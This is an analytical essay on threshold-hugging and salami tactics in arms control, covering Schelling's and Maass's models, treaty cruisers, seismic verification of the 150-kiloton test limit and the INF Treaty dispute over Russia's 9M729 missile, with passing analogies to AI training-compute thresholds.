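# Threshold-hugging and salami tactics in arms control and AI agreements

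## How limits are approached and passed in small steps

Arms control agreements often use numbers to limit what a party may do, such as the tonnage of its warships, the explosive yield of its nuclear tests, the range of its missiles or the enrichment of its uranium. More recently, lawmakers have written numerical thresholds into laws on artificial intelligence, usually for training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. When a limit is a number, each party knows how much it can do without breaking the agreement, and a party that intends to go further can judge how small an excess the others will probably overlook.

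Threshold-hugging means staying just within a limit while gaining as much as possible of what the limit exists to prevent. If a treaty limits cruisers to 10,000 tons, for example, a navy can design every cruiser at 10,000 tons with the largest guns allowed and break no rule. Using salami tactics means reaching a prohibited or contested result through steps that are each too small to provoke a serious response. These tactics end in a breach, or at least in the result the agreement was meant to prevent. Iran's moves past the limits of its nuclear deal after 2019 are a recent example. The other parties have no legal grounds to object to threshold-hugging, so they can only match it or renegotiate the limit. They have grounds to object to every step of salami tactics, but may let each one go because it is small.

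A bright-line limit is one that the parties state so precisely, usually as a number, that compliance can be measured. A discretionary standard, such as "significant non-performance", requires someone to judge the conduct after it happens. A single agreement may contain both, as the Washington Naval Treaty does (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Article XI limits cruisers to 10,000 tons, which a naval architect can check. Article XXI entitles a power to call a conference when, in its own opinion, a change of circumstances has materially affected its naval defence.

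### Schelling on the edges of a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that children invented salami tactics. A parent tells a child to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper and argues that it all averages out. Soon the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

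Schelling's explanation is that most commitments are vague at the edges. Even careful statutes and contracts leave doubtful areas, and people who guard their rights jealously will still overlook a small trespass because litigation is expensive. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Every commitment therefore has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where it lies. An opponent can find out by probing. He stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if he meets resistance he calls it an accident. If he meets none, he continues or expands the operation and has a precedent for it. Where conduct ranges continuously from trivial to serious, he can increase it "by imperceptible degrees". Schelling's example is a truce whose violations grow steadily larger, though no single violation prompts a response.

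A numerical limit draws the sharp line that a vague commitment lacks, but this solves only part of the problem. A 10,100-ton cruiser clearly violates a 10,000-ton limit, yet it is hardly more threatening than one that complies. A party using salami tactics is interested in the point at which the others will act, which lies somewhere above the written limit.

A state that ignores early steps and objects to a later one also takes on a harder task, because it has moved from deterrence to what Schelling calls compellence. Deterrence is a threat to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence is a threat to make an opponent do something. To deter, a state prepares its threat and waits for the opponent to move first. To compel, it must begin an action and sustain it until the opponent gives way. The demand is harder to specify too, because "go back" raises the question of how far,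 while "stop where you are" is simple.

Cold War planners faced the problem of small steps in Berlin. *Credible Commitments*, a text on the theory of deterrence, describes a sequence in which a Soviet division arrives to keep order after border clashes, then the corridor to West Berlin closes, then East Germany offers to supply the cut-off city. At each stage somebody can deny that an invasion has taken place, and at the end the Soviets hold Berlin. A threat to answer "an invasion" would not deter such a sequence. American planners needed a threat that would deter small steps and that the United States would actually want to carry out.

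### Ten steps, each too small to answer

A simple model shows why sensible governments let limits be passed in small steps. One party plans ten steps, each of which does 1 unit of harm to the other party, the responder. Responding does the responder 3 units of harm through lost trade, diplomatic strain or risk of war. In the simplest version, a response undoes the current step and ends the series.

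A responder that judges each step alone compares a loss of 3 from responding with a loss of 1 from letting the step pass, and stays silent. The comparison is the same at the second step, because the harm already suffered doesn't depend on what it now chooses. Each decision is correct on its own terms, but after ten steps the responder has lost 10, whereas responding to the first step would have meant losing 3.

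A responder who looks ahead compares the 3 units it would lose by responding with all the harm still to come. If it acts at step *k*, it has already absorbed *k* − 1 units, so its total loss is *k* + 2. That total is 3 at the first step, 7 at the fifth and 10 at the eighth, the same as never acting. From the ninth step on, a response loses more than it saves. Because delay leaves less harm to prevent, the last two steps are safe even from a responder who can see the whole plan.

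The responder usually cannot see the other party's plan. Let *q* be the responder's estimate of the probability that the other party will take all ten steps if nobody stops it, and suppose that otherwise it will stop after one. The expected loss from staying silent at the first step is then 1 + 9*q*, which exceeds 3 once *q* is above 2/9, or about 22 percent. A moderate suspicion is therefore enough to justify responding at the first step.

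The responder also needs some confidence that its response will work. Let *v* be the probability that it works, and suppose that if it fails, the responder bears both the burden of responding and the harm. Acting at the first step is then worthwhile only if *v*(1 + 9*q*) > 3. If the response works half the time, *q* must exceed 5/9, about 56 percent. If it works three times in ten or less, acting is not justified even when the responder is certain that all ten steps will be taken.

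This argument depends heavily on the assumption that one response ends the series, which is true only if the other party expects another response to its next attempt. Suppose instead that each response undoes a single step and the other party then tries the next one anyway. The responder loses 30 by responding to all ten steps and 10 by accepting them all. Reasoning backwards from the last step also favors acceptance. At the tenth step, there are no later steps to prevent, so the responder accepts a loss of 1 rather than 3. Since it will accept the tenth step whatever it did at the ninth, it accepts the ninth too, and so on back to the first. On these numbers alone, nobody should believe a threat to answer every step.

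Deterring small steps requires making inaction worse for the responder. If letting a step pass brings the responder more than 2 units of loss on top of the harm itself, responding is always the better choice. An opponent who knows this, and who would lose by provoking a response, has no reason to begin. Schelling argued that the extra loss comes from what an opponent learns to expect elsewhere. If the United States let the Soviet Union have California, it could not then make the Soviets believe that Oregon or Texas was out of reach; they "could sue for breach of promise". Governments try to attach the same kind of loss to lesser commitments by staking their reputation on them. This method has limits because, as Schelling noted, a government does not wholly control what its opponents will believe about it.

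The other solution is a reply that cancels the step and harms the responder by less than 1 unit, which is worth making even for a responder who never looks ahead. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French forces had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Expelling them by force would have wrecked Allied unity. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it left, and the French withdrew. A graduated response applies the same thinking in advance. The parties agree on a set of replies that grow with the size or duration of the excess, so that a small excess meets a proportionate reply.

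Schelling's last suggestion was unpredictability. A state that cannot build a reputation for honouring every commitment in detail may still gain from being known to react occasionally when it doesn't have to, like a booby trap placed at random. He also noted that salami tactics can backfire. The Soviets misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold for responding.

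### When slicing pays

Schelling described the mechanism but left open when a state would choose it. The political scientist Richard Maass takes up that question in *Salami Tactics* (winter 2021–2022). He traces the term to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of getting rival parties to cut themselves up like a sausage. Maass defines salami tactics by four features: an enduring rivalry, faits accomplis (changes one side makes without the other's prior consent), a scope small enough to avoid major retaliation, and the prospect of repeating them.

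In his model a state decides whether to take a step, and its rival then decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. The rival accepts when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*),

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the probability that retaliation reverses the step, *i* the influence lost through the step and *x* the further losses that the rival expects to follow. With *r* = 3, *i* = 1 and *x* = 9*q*, this is the condition from the ten-step model. The state, for its part, gains *i* and perhaps later gains *y*, pays *c* to carry out the step, and suffers a punishment *u* if the rival retaliates. If it is sure that the rival will accept, it goes ahead whenever *i* + *y* > *c*.

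Maass concludes from this that slicing appeals most under five conditions: retaliation would hurt the rival badly, the rival could probably not reverse the step, the step itself places little burden on the slicer, the rival does not much fear further steps, and the slicer expects further gains. The last two are in tension, so a slicer does best when it privately plans ten steps but has persuaded its rival that it plans one. In the ten-step model, this means the rival puts *q* below 2/9.

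The American acquisition of Florida from Spain illustrates all five. Spain's empire was breaking apart, and war with the United States could have ended it. President Madison began in 1810 by sending a single agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge without any formal American military commitment, and Madison annexed the district a month later. By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, so Spain had little control left to restore. The American government disowned its agents and generals when that was convenient, and offered Spain a firm boundary further west. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that boundary, instructed the American minister in Mexico to raise the question of moving it.

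A state may slice even when it expects punishment. If retaliation is certain, Maass's inequality becomes (1 − *v*)(*i* + *y*) > *c* + *u*. If a slicer values the ten steps at 10 and its rival's retaliation works four times in ten, the rival is right to retaliate, because 0.4 × 10 is more than 3. The slicer still expects to keep 6, and goes ahead if its costs and punishment total less than that. In Maass's reading, President Putin probably foresaw sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but judged that they would not get it back for Ukraine. Russia's prime minister later estimated that the sanctions had cost more than $100 billion by the end of 2015.

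The two cases give the model only modest support. Maass picked them because they fit it closely, and he does not examine cases where a state could have used salami tactics but did not, which he leaves for later work. He cites a count by Dan Altman, another political scientist, who found that states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. This shows that faits accomplis are common, but not that they come in series. Russia itself abandoned small steps and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, shortly after the article appeared. Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II* argues that the contrast supports Maass, because conquests made in small steps can last longer than large and bloody ones.

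A state that gains territory today may be stronger tomorrow. In *Bargaining Over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon modelled two states whose current division of territory sets their odds of winning a later war. In each period, one state imposes a new division and the other accepts it or fights. The equilibrium looks like salami tactics. Each concession leaves the state that makes it less able to resist the next, so the 3 units in the ten-step model would rise as the series went on. Exceeding an arms limit has this effect only where the excess gives a real military advantage.

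Salami tactics can also work better against several parties than against one. Robert Farley argues in *Slice that Salami!* that they work best against a coalition whose members are not equally committed, but they can work even when the members have equal stakes. Suppose that ten steps do 10 units of harm in total, split equally among five parties, and that a party loses 3 units if it responds alone. Each party loses only 2 units if nobody responds, so none will act alone, even if it foresees every step. Many arms control agreements have several parties, and so have a weakness that two-party agreements lack.

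### The treaty cruisers

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to end a race to build battleships. It capped each power's total tonnage in aircraft carriers and in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States, for example, could have 525,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan 315,000. The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons each and their guns to a calibre of 8 inches, but it did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. The United States had also proposed a cap on the total tonnage of these ships, according to GlobalSecurity's *Treaty Cruiser*, but the treaty did not include one.

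The negotiators wanted to stop navies from building ever larger cruisers to replace the battleships they had given up. Navies then raced to build cruisers of the maximum size. Designers had a fixed weight to work with, and they used it for guns, speed and range, leaving little for armour. Britain built thirteen County-class ships, each with eight 8-inch guns, long range and hardly any armour. The American Pensacola class displaced 9,100 tons and carried ten 8-inch guns, but its side armour was too thin to stop an 8-inch shell.

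The negotiators set the 10,000-ton limit at the size of the largest cruisers already built or planned. American planners had spent the two years before the conference designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Britain had just built its Hawkins class at slightly under 10,000 tons and did not want a larger type to outmatch it. The treaty therefore did not create the 10,000-ton cruiser on its own, but it ruled out larger ones and left cruisers as the main class of large surface ship in which a navy could still compete by numbers.

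The definition of tonnage also shaped the ships. The powers counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and armed for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. A Pensacola could therefore lawfully displace 11,512 tons at full load.

Other ships exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers had standard displacements of 11,326 to 11,712 tons, which was 13 to 17 percent over. Japan's Myōkō class grew beyond the limit during construction because the naval general staff pressed the designers for more weapons, and the navy later had to rebuild the ships to reduce their weight. Even a small excess changed a ship's legal category, because the treaty defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than a carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. Under that definition, an 11,700-ton cruiser was a capital ship, and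 Italy could build new capital ships only as replacements within a fixed total.

These overweight cruisers do not quite fit Maass's definition of salami tactics, which involves faits accomplis. A fait accompli confronts a rival with a change and leaves it to react, whereas a navy that understates a ship's weight hopes its rival will never notice. Hidden excess is ordinary cheating, but it becomes a step in salami tactics once the other parties learn of it and let it pass, because the next excess can then start from that higher level.

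Japan also made use of the treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships displacing more than 10,000 tons. In November 1929 it laid down the *Ryūjō*, which carried 48 aircraft but displaced about 7,900 tons, so the ship did not count against Japan's 81,000-ton allowance for carriers. By 1936 its displacement had grown to 10,400 tons.

The powers tried to close the gap for cruisers at the London conference of 1930. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, reports that the terms allowed at most 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and set separate tonnage totals for light cruisers, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. A light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons. Japan answered with the Mogami class, which it declared as 10,000-ton light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. They displaced more than 12,000 tons, and from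 the outset the navy planned to exchange their turrets for ones with 8-inch guns. The United States then built the Brooklyn class, which put light-cruiser guns on what was in effect a heavy-cruiser hull, and never fitted the larger guns. Both classes hugged the new gun limit, but the Japanese ships also concealed excess weight and were meant to cross into the heavier category later.

### Limit, measurement, declaration, response

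The Zara case makes it possible to separate four things that people tend to run together when they call an agreement weak or strong.

A bright-line limit makes compliance a question of measurement, but it does not ensure that anyone can measure it. The treaty set a clear limit and specified what to include in a ship's displacement, but it required the powers to report displacement only for new capital ships and carriers and for warships they built for countries outside the treaty. It did not provide for inspections. For another navy's cruisers, a government had to rely on the owner's figure or its own intelligence.

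A breach declaration is a formal statement by a party or body that another party has broken its commitments. The Washington treaty made nobody responsible for issuing one. Any government could have protested about an Italian cruiser, but the protest would have had no particular legal effect. Declaring a breach requires judgement even when the limit is exact, because someone must decide whether an excess of 100 tons, or of 1,700, justifies a public accusation and whether the evidence supports it.

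The treaty named no penalties. A power could ask for a conference under Article XXI, suspend its obligations if it went to war, or leave after giving two years' notice, though no withdrawal could take effect before the end of 1936. A government that suspected an overweight cruiser in 1932 could therefore complain, build an overweight cruiser of its own, or start to dismantle the whole settlement. As in the ten-step model, the harm was small and the response was far too large for it.

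Later agreements have tried to combine these parts. A trigger is the condition that, once met, permits or requires other parties to respond. Negotiators can attach it to the conduct itself, to an inspector's finding or to a breach declaration, and that choice determines who must act before a response can begin. A state's formal complaint started snapback, the procedure in UN Security Council Resolution 2231 that restored sanctions on Iran unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A tolerance band is a stated margin within which exceeding the limit leads to consultation rather than penalties. With a band of 3 percent on a 10,000-ton limit, a cruiser of 10,200 tons would have led to a meeting of experts, while the Zaras would have been well outside the band.

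## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. That limit is roughly the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

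A government can estimate the yield of a foreign nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, because the explosion shakes the ground as an earthquake does. Navies in the 1920s had no good way to weigh a foreign cruiser. In the 1980s the American government used seismic estimates to accuse the Soviet Union of probable cheating, but seismologists used much the same data to argue that it had complied.

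### How the leaders reached 150

The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev describes how the limit was chosen in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). The Soviet weapons agencies wanted a separate quota for each level of yield, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The negotiators then finished the rest of the text and left the number blank.

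One of Henry Kissinger's former deputies later told Timerbaev that the leaders settled on 150 kilotons by bargaining. In this account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko agreed on 200, and at the summit Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev accepted over Gromyko's objection. Timerbaev was not in the room, but he considers the story fairly reliable.

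The limit did restrict testing. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, an American negotiator, counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. But the limit came at a convenient time, since by Timerbaev's account the United States and the Soviet Union had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads.

The parties also had to keep weapon tests from passing as civil engineering. The Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to create gas stores and experiment with canals, and a nuclear device for digging canals is essentially the same as a weapon. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Under the treaty, any explosion inside a declared weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. Ifft points out that this meant no one had to judge intent.

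### From ground motion to kilotons

The standard account of how yields were estimated is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress. Analysts usually began with the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the deep Earth and reaches a distant station first. They calculated its magnitude as

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*,

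where *A* is the size of the ground motion in nanometres, *T* is the duration of one cycle in seconds and *C* corrects for distance. Logarithms here are to base 10. They then found the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from a relation of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + bias correction.

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions whose yield is known, and the bias correction allows for differences between test sites. The American government classified the constants it used. One published relation for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log *Y*. Its constants already account for the site's geology.

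By that relation, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 6.20. If a network measures 6.30 instead, then log *Y* = (6.30 − 4.48)/0.79 = 2.30, and the estimated yield is about 201 kilotons. An error of less than 2 percent in the magnitude produces an error of 34 percent in the yield. An equal error in the other direction gives an estimate of 112 kilotons.

Because errors in magnitude multiply or divide the yield, seismologists express uncertainty as a factor. With a factor of 2, the true yield has a 95 percent chance of lying between half the estimate and twice the estimate. The size of this factor was itself in dispute:

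| Method, and who gave the figure | Factor | 95 percent range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Existing seismic methods (Reagan administration) | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined (Office of Technology Assessment) | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 100 to 225, at best |
| The same, after calibrating the Soviet site (Office of Technology Assessment) | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Cable beside the explosion (Reagan administration) | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
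| Soviet seismologists at their own site | 1.2 | 125 to 180 |

### The charge of likely violation

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet activities in a number of tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. There were two seismic arguments for the charge. Several Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes well above those of 150-kiloton American tests, and the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown after the treaty's first two years.

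Seismologists objected to the first argument because the same explosion looks bigger in eastern Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a passing P wave, while the old, cold, solid rock beneath eastern Kazakhstan transmits the wave strongly. Evernden and Marsh (1987) describe the effect at both Soviet test sites.

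Seismologists can work out the size of this bias from surface waves, which run along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock. When they plotted P-wave magnitudes against surface-wave magnitudes, the Nevada and Soviet tests were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units apart. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a study of the larger Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982, also found a large bias. If the offset is 0.35 and the slope of 0.79 holds at both sites, an analyst who applied the Nevada relation uncorrected would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 416 kilotons.

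American officials corrected for this, and over a decade they raised the correction several times on the advice of scientific panels. The argument was over whether it was large enough yet. British seismologists used a method that allowed more fully for the geology and gave lower estimates of Soviet yields. Ifft recalls that these "yield wars" went on for years before the Americans accepted that the British estimates were better.

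Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University geophysicist who had served on the 1974 American delegation, and his colleagues applied a correction of 0.35 to the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986. From P waves alone, they estimated yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface-wave data, which they had for two of the tests, lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. The conclusion depends heavily on the correction. With 0.25 instead of 0.35, the P-wave average would be about 204 kilotons, roughly a third above the limit.

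Using a correction somewhat below 0.35, the Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

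The growth in Soviet yields was weaker evidence. It suggested cheating only if the Soviet Union had tested right up to the limit in the first two years. Yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

### Why more measurements did not settle it

Robert Barker, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in early 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, with 95 percent probability, have a yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such explosions would both measure that low is about one in 1,600, and for three it is about one in 64,000. A country that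 cheated would also risk an error in the other direction, since a 300-kiloton test could measure 450.

This reply is right about random error, which varies unpredictably from one test to the next. But the chances can be multiplied together only if the errors are independent, and the same assessment attributes most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields to systematic error, because nobody had calibrated the site. If the bias correction was too large, every Soviet test would look too small, and three large explosions could all pass as compliant for the same reason. Too small a correction would make an honest country repeatedly appear to break the limit.

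Averaging over more stations does not reduce an error they all share. If each station's magnitude has an independent random error of 0.15, the average of 100 stations has a random error of only 0.015, equivalent to less than 5 percent of the yield. An uncorrected bias of 0.35 would still multiply the yield estimate by 2.8, and the result would look very precise.

Near the limit, an error in the correction can make honest compliance indistinguishable from small cheating. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons and its rival's correction is 0.05 magnitude units too small, the rival's network will put the tests at about 174 kilotons. It would get the same result if the country really tested at 174 kilotons and the correction were right. More P-wave measurements would not help distinguish the two cases, because the measurements would agree with each other in both.

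Random error can also make a compliant country appear to violate the limit. If a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and its rival measures them with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one measurement will be 225 kilotons or more. Such false alarms also matter for AI training runs close to a compute limit. Analysts can address random error by looking at the whole pattern of tests. To address a bias shared by all the measurements, they need a method with different sources of error, such as surface waves, or an explosion with an independently measured yield.

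### A cable beside the bomb

The 1974 negotiators had foreseen the problem. The treaty's protocol required each country to describe the geology of its test sites and give the yields of two past or future explosions in each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the countries were to exchange this data only when they ratified the treaty. In 1976 both governments announced that they would observe the limit in the meantime, so for 14 years neither had the data meant to help it check the other's compliance.

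The Reagan administration would not ratify the treaty until the Soviets agreed to better verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out this position. The position was partly circular, because ratification would have brought data that improved the yield estimates. But the administration had a point, because the original protocol gave neither side a way to check the calibration yields the other declared.

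It proposed a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, typically drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it out from the bottom up. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the rate at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The distance between the cable and the bomb must be known precisely, since an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. CORRTEX avoids the bias from the deep rock because it takes its measurement within metres of the bomb.

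The yield limit did not change between 1974 and 1987, but American officials came to require more accurate verification. In 1974 they accepted an uncertainty of a factor of 2, at less than 95 percent confidence. By 1987 they were asking for a factor of 1.3, the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX. The Office of Technology Assessment reported a widespread belief that they had chosen the standard to suit that method.

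The Soviet Union agreed to a trial in which Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and Americans measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test from seismic waves alone, using curves derived before the experiment. The on-site measurements gave a very close figure, which supported the larger bias correction and the earlier conclusion that past Soviet tests had complied. But this was only one explosion, and the seismic estimate still had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68 percent confidence. At the usual 95 percent level the factor is about 1.6, giving a range of roughly 70 to 183 kilotons. Seismic waves alone therefore could not rule out a breach at that level of confidence, even for a test well under the limit.

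New protocols followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The protocols provided for cable measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Soviet teams monitored only two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992, and American teams monitored none, because Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1991. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviets ever exceeded 150 kilotons, and how often the Americans did so by accident.

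### One or two slight breaches a year

Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so even a country that meant to comply might exceed the limit. The Soviet side raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, and the two governments later agreed on one. Under the full text, as given by FAS, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern, and either party could ask for consultations.

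This was a loose tolerance band. The parties capped the number of breaches but did not put a figure on "slight". They also made the allowance depend on intent, which seismometers cannot measure. The understanding covered only real overshoots by the testing country, not the rival's measurement errors, which were larger and caused most of the trouble.

Those errors created a second margin that nobody had negotiated. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the treaty to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that standard, it reasoned, a yield estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before one could conclude that a violation had probably occurred. A country could not safely test at 185 kilotons, because the test might register well over 200, but it could hope to explain away a rare result in that region.

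A rough calculation shows how much the written allowance raised the yield a country could plan for. Suppose a country conducts ten large tests a year and its actual yields scatter around the planned yield with a standard deviation of 10 percent. To limit accidental breaches to one in ten years, it has to plan for about 122 kilotons. If it is allowed two a year, it can plan for about 138. The allowance therefore adds about 16 kilotons, but the planned yield must still stay below 150. A country that planned for exactly 150 would exceed the limit in about five tests a year, which is more than the two allowed.

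The Soviet record is more consistent with treating the allowance for slight breaches as room for error than as a higher limit. Sykes and his colleagues' P-wave estimates put three of the six largest tests above 150 kilotons, one each in 1979, 1981 and 1982. Even if all three exceeded the limit, their number was within the allowance. It is harder to say whether all three breaches were slight, because the 1981 estimate was 176 kilotons, or 17 percent over the limit. The heaviest Zara-class cruiser exceeded its tonnage limit by the same proportion. Including surface waves in the 1981 estimate reduces the excess to 7 percent.

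A country could still have used the allowance for salami tactics by slightly exceeding the limit twice a year and apologizing each time. The United States tried to prevent this by telling the Soviet Union that it would review each breach to check whether it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. This warning added a discretionary standard to the numerical limit. A single 160-kiloton test could be an accident, but officials in Washington would have to decide when repeated tests of that size were deliberate.

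## The 500-kilometre limit on ground-launched missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets after their engines burn out, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like aircraft. It applied whether the missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads, but it did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

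In July 2014 the American government announced that Russia had violated the ban with a new cruise missile, and five years later the United States withdrew from the treaty. The dispute was over whether two sets of test flights, each apparently lawful, involved the same missile. This differed from the dispute over nuclear tests, in which both governments knew which explosions counted but disagreed about their size.

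### How the treaty defined range

Article VII of the treaty, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), defines range differently for the two kinds of missile. A new ballistic missile's range is the longest distance to which its owner has tested it. A new cruise missile's range is the farthest it can fly in its standard design before its fuel runs out. Radars and satellites can record the tests that determine a ballistic missile's range, but a single flight is unlikely to reveal a cruise missile's maximum range, because the missile can turn in flight or come down with fuel left. A flight proves only that a cruise missile can fly at least as far as it flew, so one that flew 480 kilometres may still be able to exceed the 500-kilometre limit.

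If one missile of a type had a banned range, every missile of that type was illegal, so a state could not keep a banned missile by promising to fire it only over short distances. A similar rule applied to launchers.

The treaty made an exception for land tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Such a cruise missile could fly any distance if it was launched from a fixed launcher at a test site, and the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from those for ground-launched missiles. The missile also had to be "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". A satellite can photograph a launcher, but this last condition depends on what the owner plans to do with the missile. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions had avoided questions about a country's plans.

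### Two sets of flights

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* presented the American government's case publicly in late November 2018, describing the tests of a Russian missile called the 9M729. Coats said Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could reach a banned range and be fired from a vehicle.

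The U.S. State Department (2019) added that both sets of tests took place at Kapustin Yar, a test range in western Russia, and that the fixed launcher stood on a part of the range where Russia had previously tested lawful missiles. The missile's designer, the Novator bureau, was also developing two similar weapons, the shorter-range 9M728 for the army's mobile Iskander system and the long-range Kalibr for ships. An outside observer could easily have mistaken the long flights for Kalibr tests and the short ones for Iskander tests, and Coats said that Russia probably counted on this.

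The long flights were lawful only if Russia intended the missile for ships or aircraft, and the short flights were lawful only if the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. Both conditions could be met only if the flights tested two different missiles, because a single missile's long flights would have shown that it could exceed 500 kilometres, and its mobile launcher would have shown that Russia meant to use it on land. If the American account is right, neither set of flights was permitted, though each looked permitted on its own. Limits on AI training raise a similar question when a developer divides the training of one model into stages.

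American analysts therefore had to show that the missile on the mobile launcher was the same type that had flown more than 500 kilometres from the fixed launcher. Measuring the flights more accurately would not have proved this. The analysts did not need to observe a flight of more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly on a full tank.

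### Russia's answer

Russia denied that the 9M729 had ever flown a banned distance. At a briefing near Moscow on 23 January 2019, Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky gave its range as 480 kilometres, 10 less than the 9M728's, according to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He said that a larger warhead and a new control system had made the missile heavier, and that troops could not add fuel because the factory loaded a fixed amount. If he was right, the missile's range was 4 percent below the limit, which made it a legal example of threshold-hugging.

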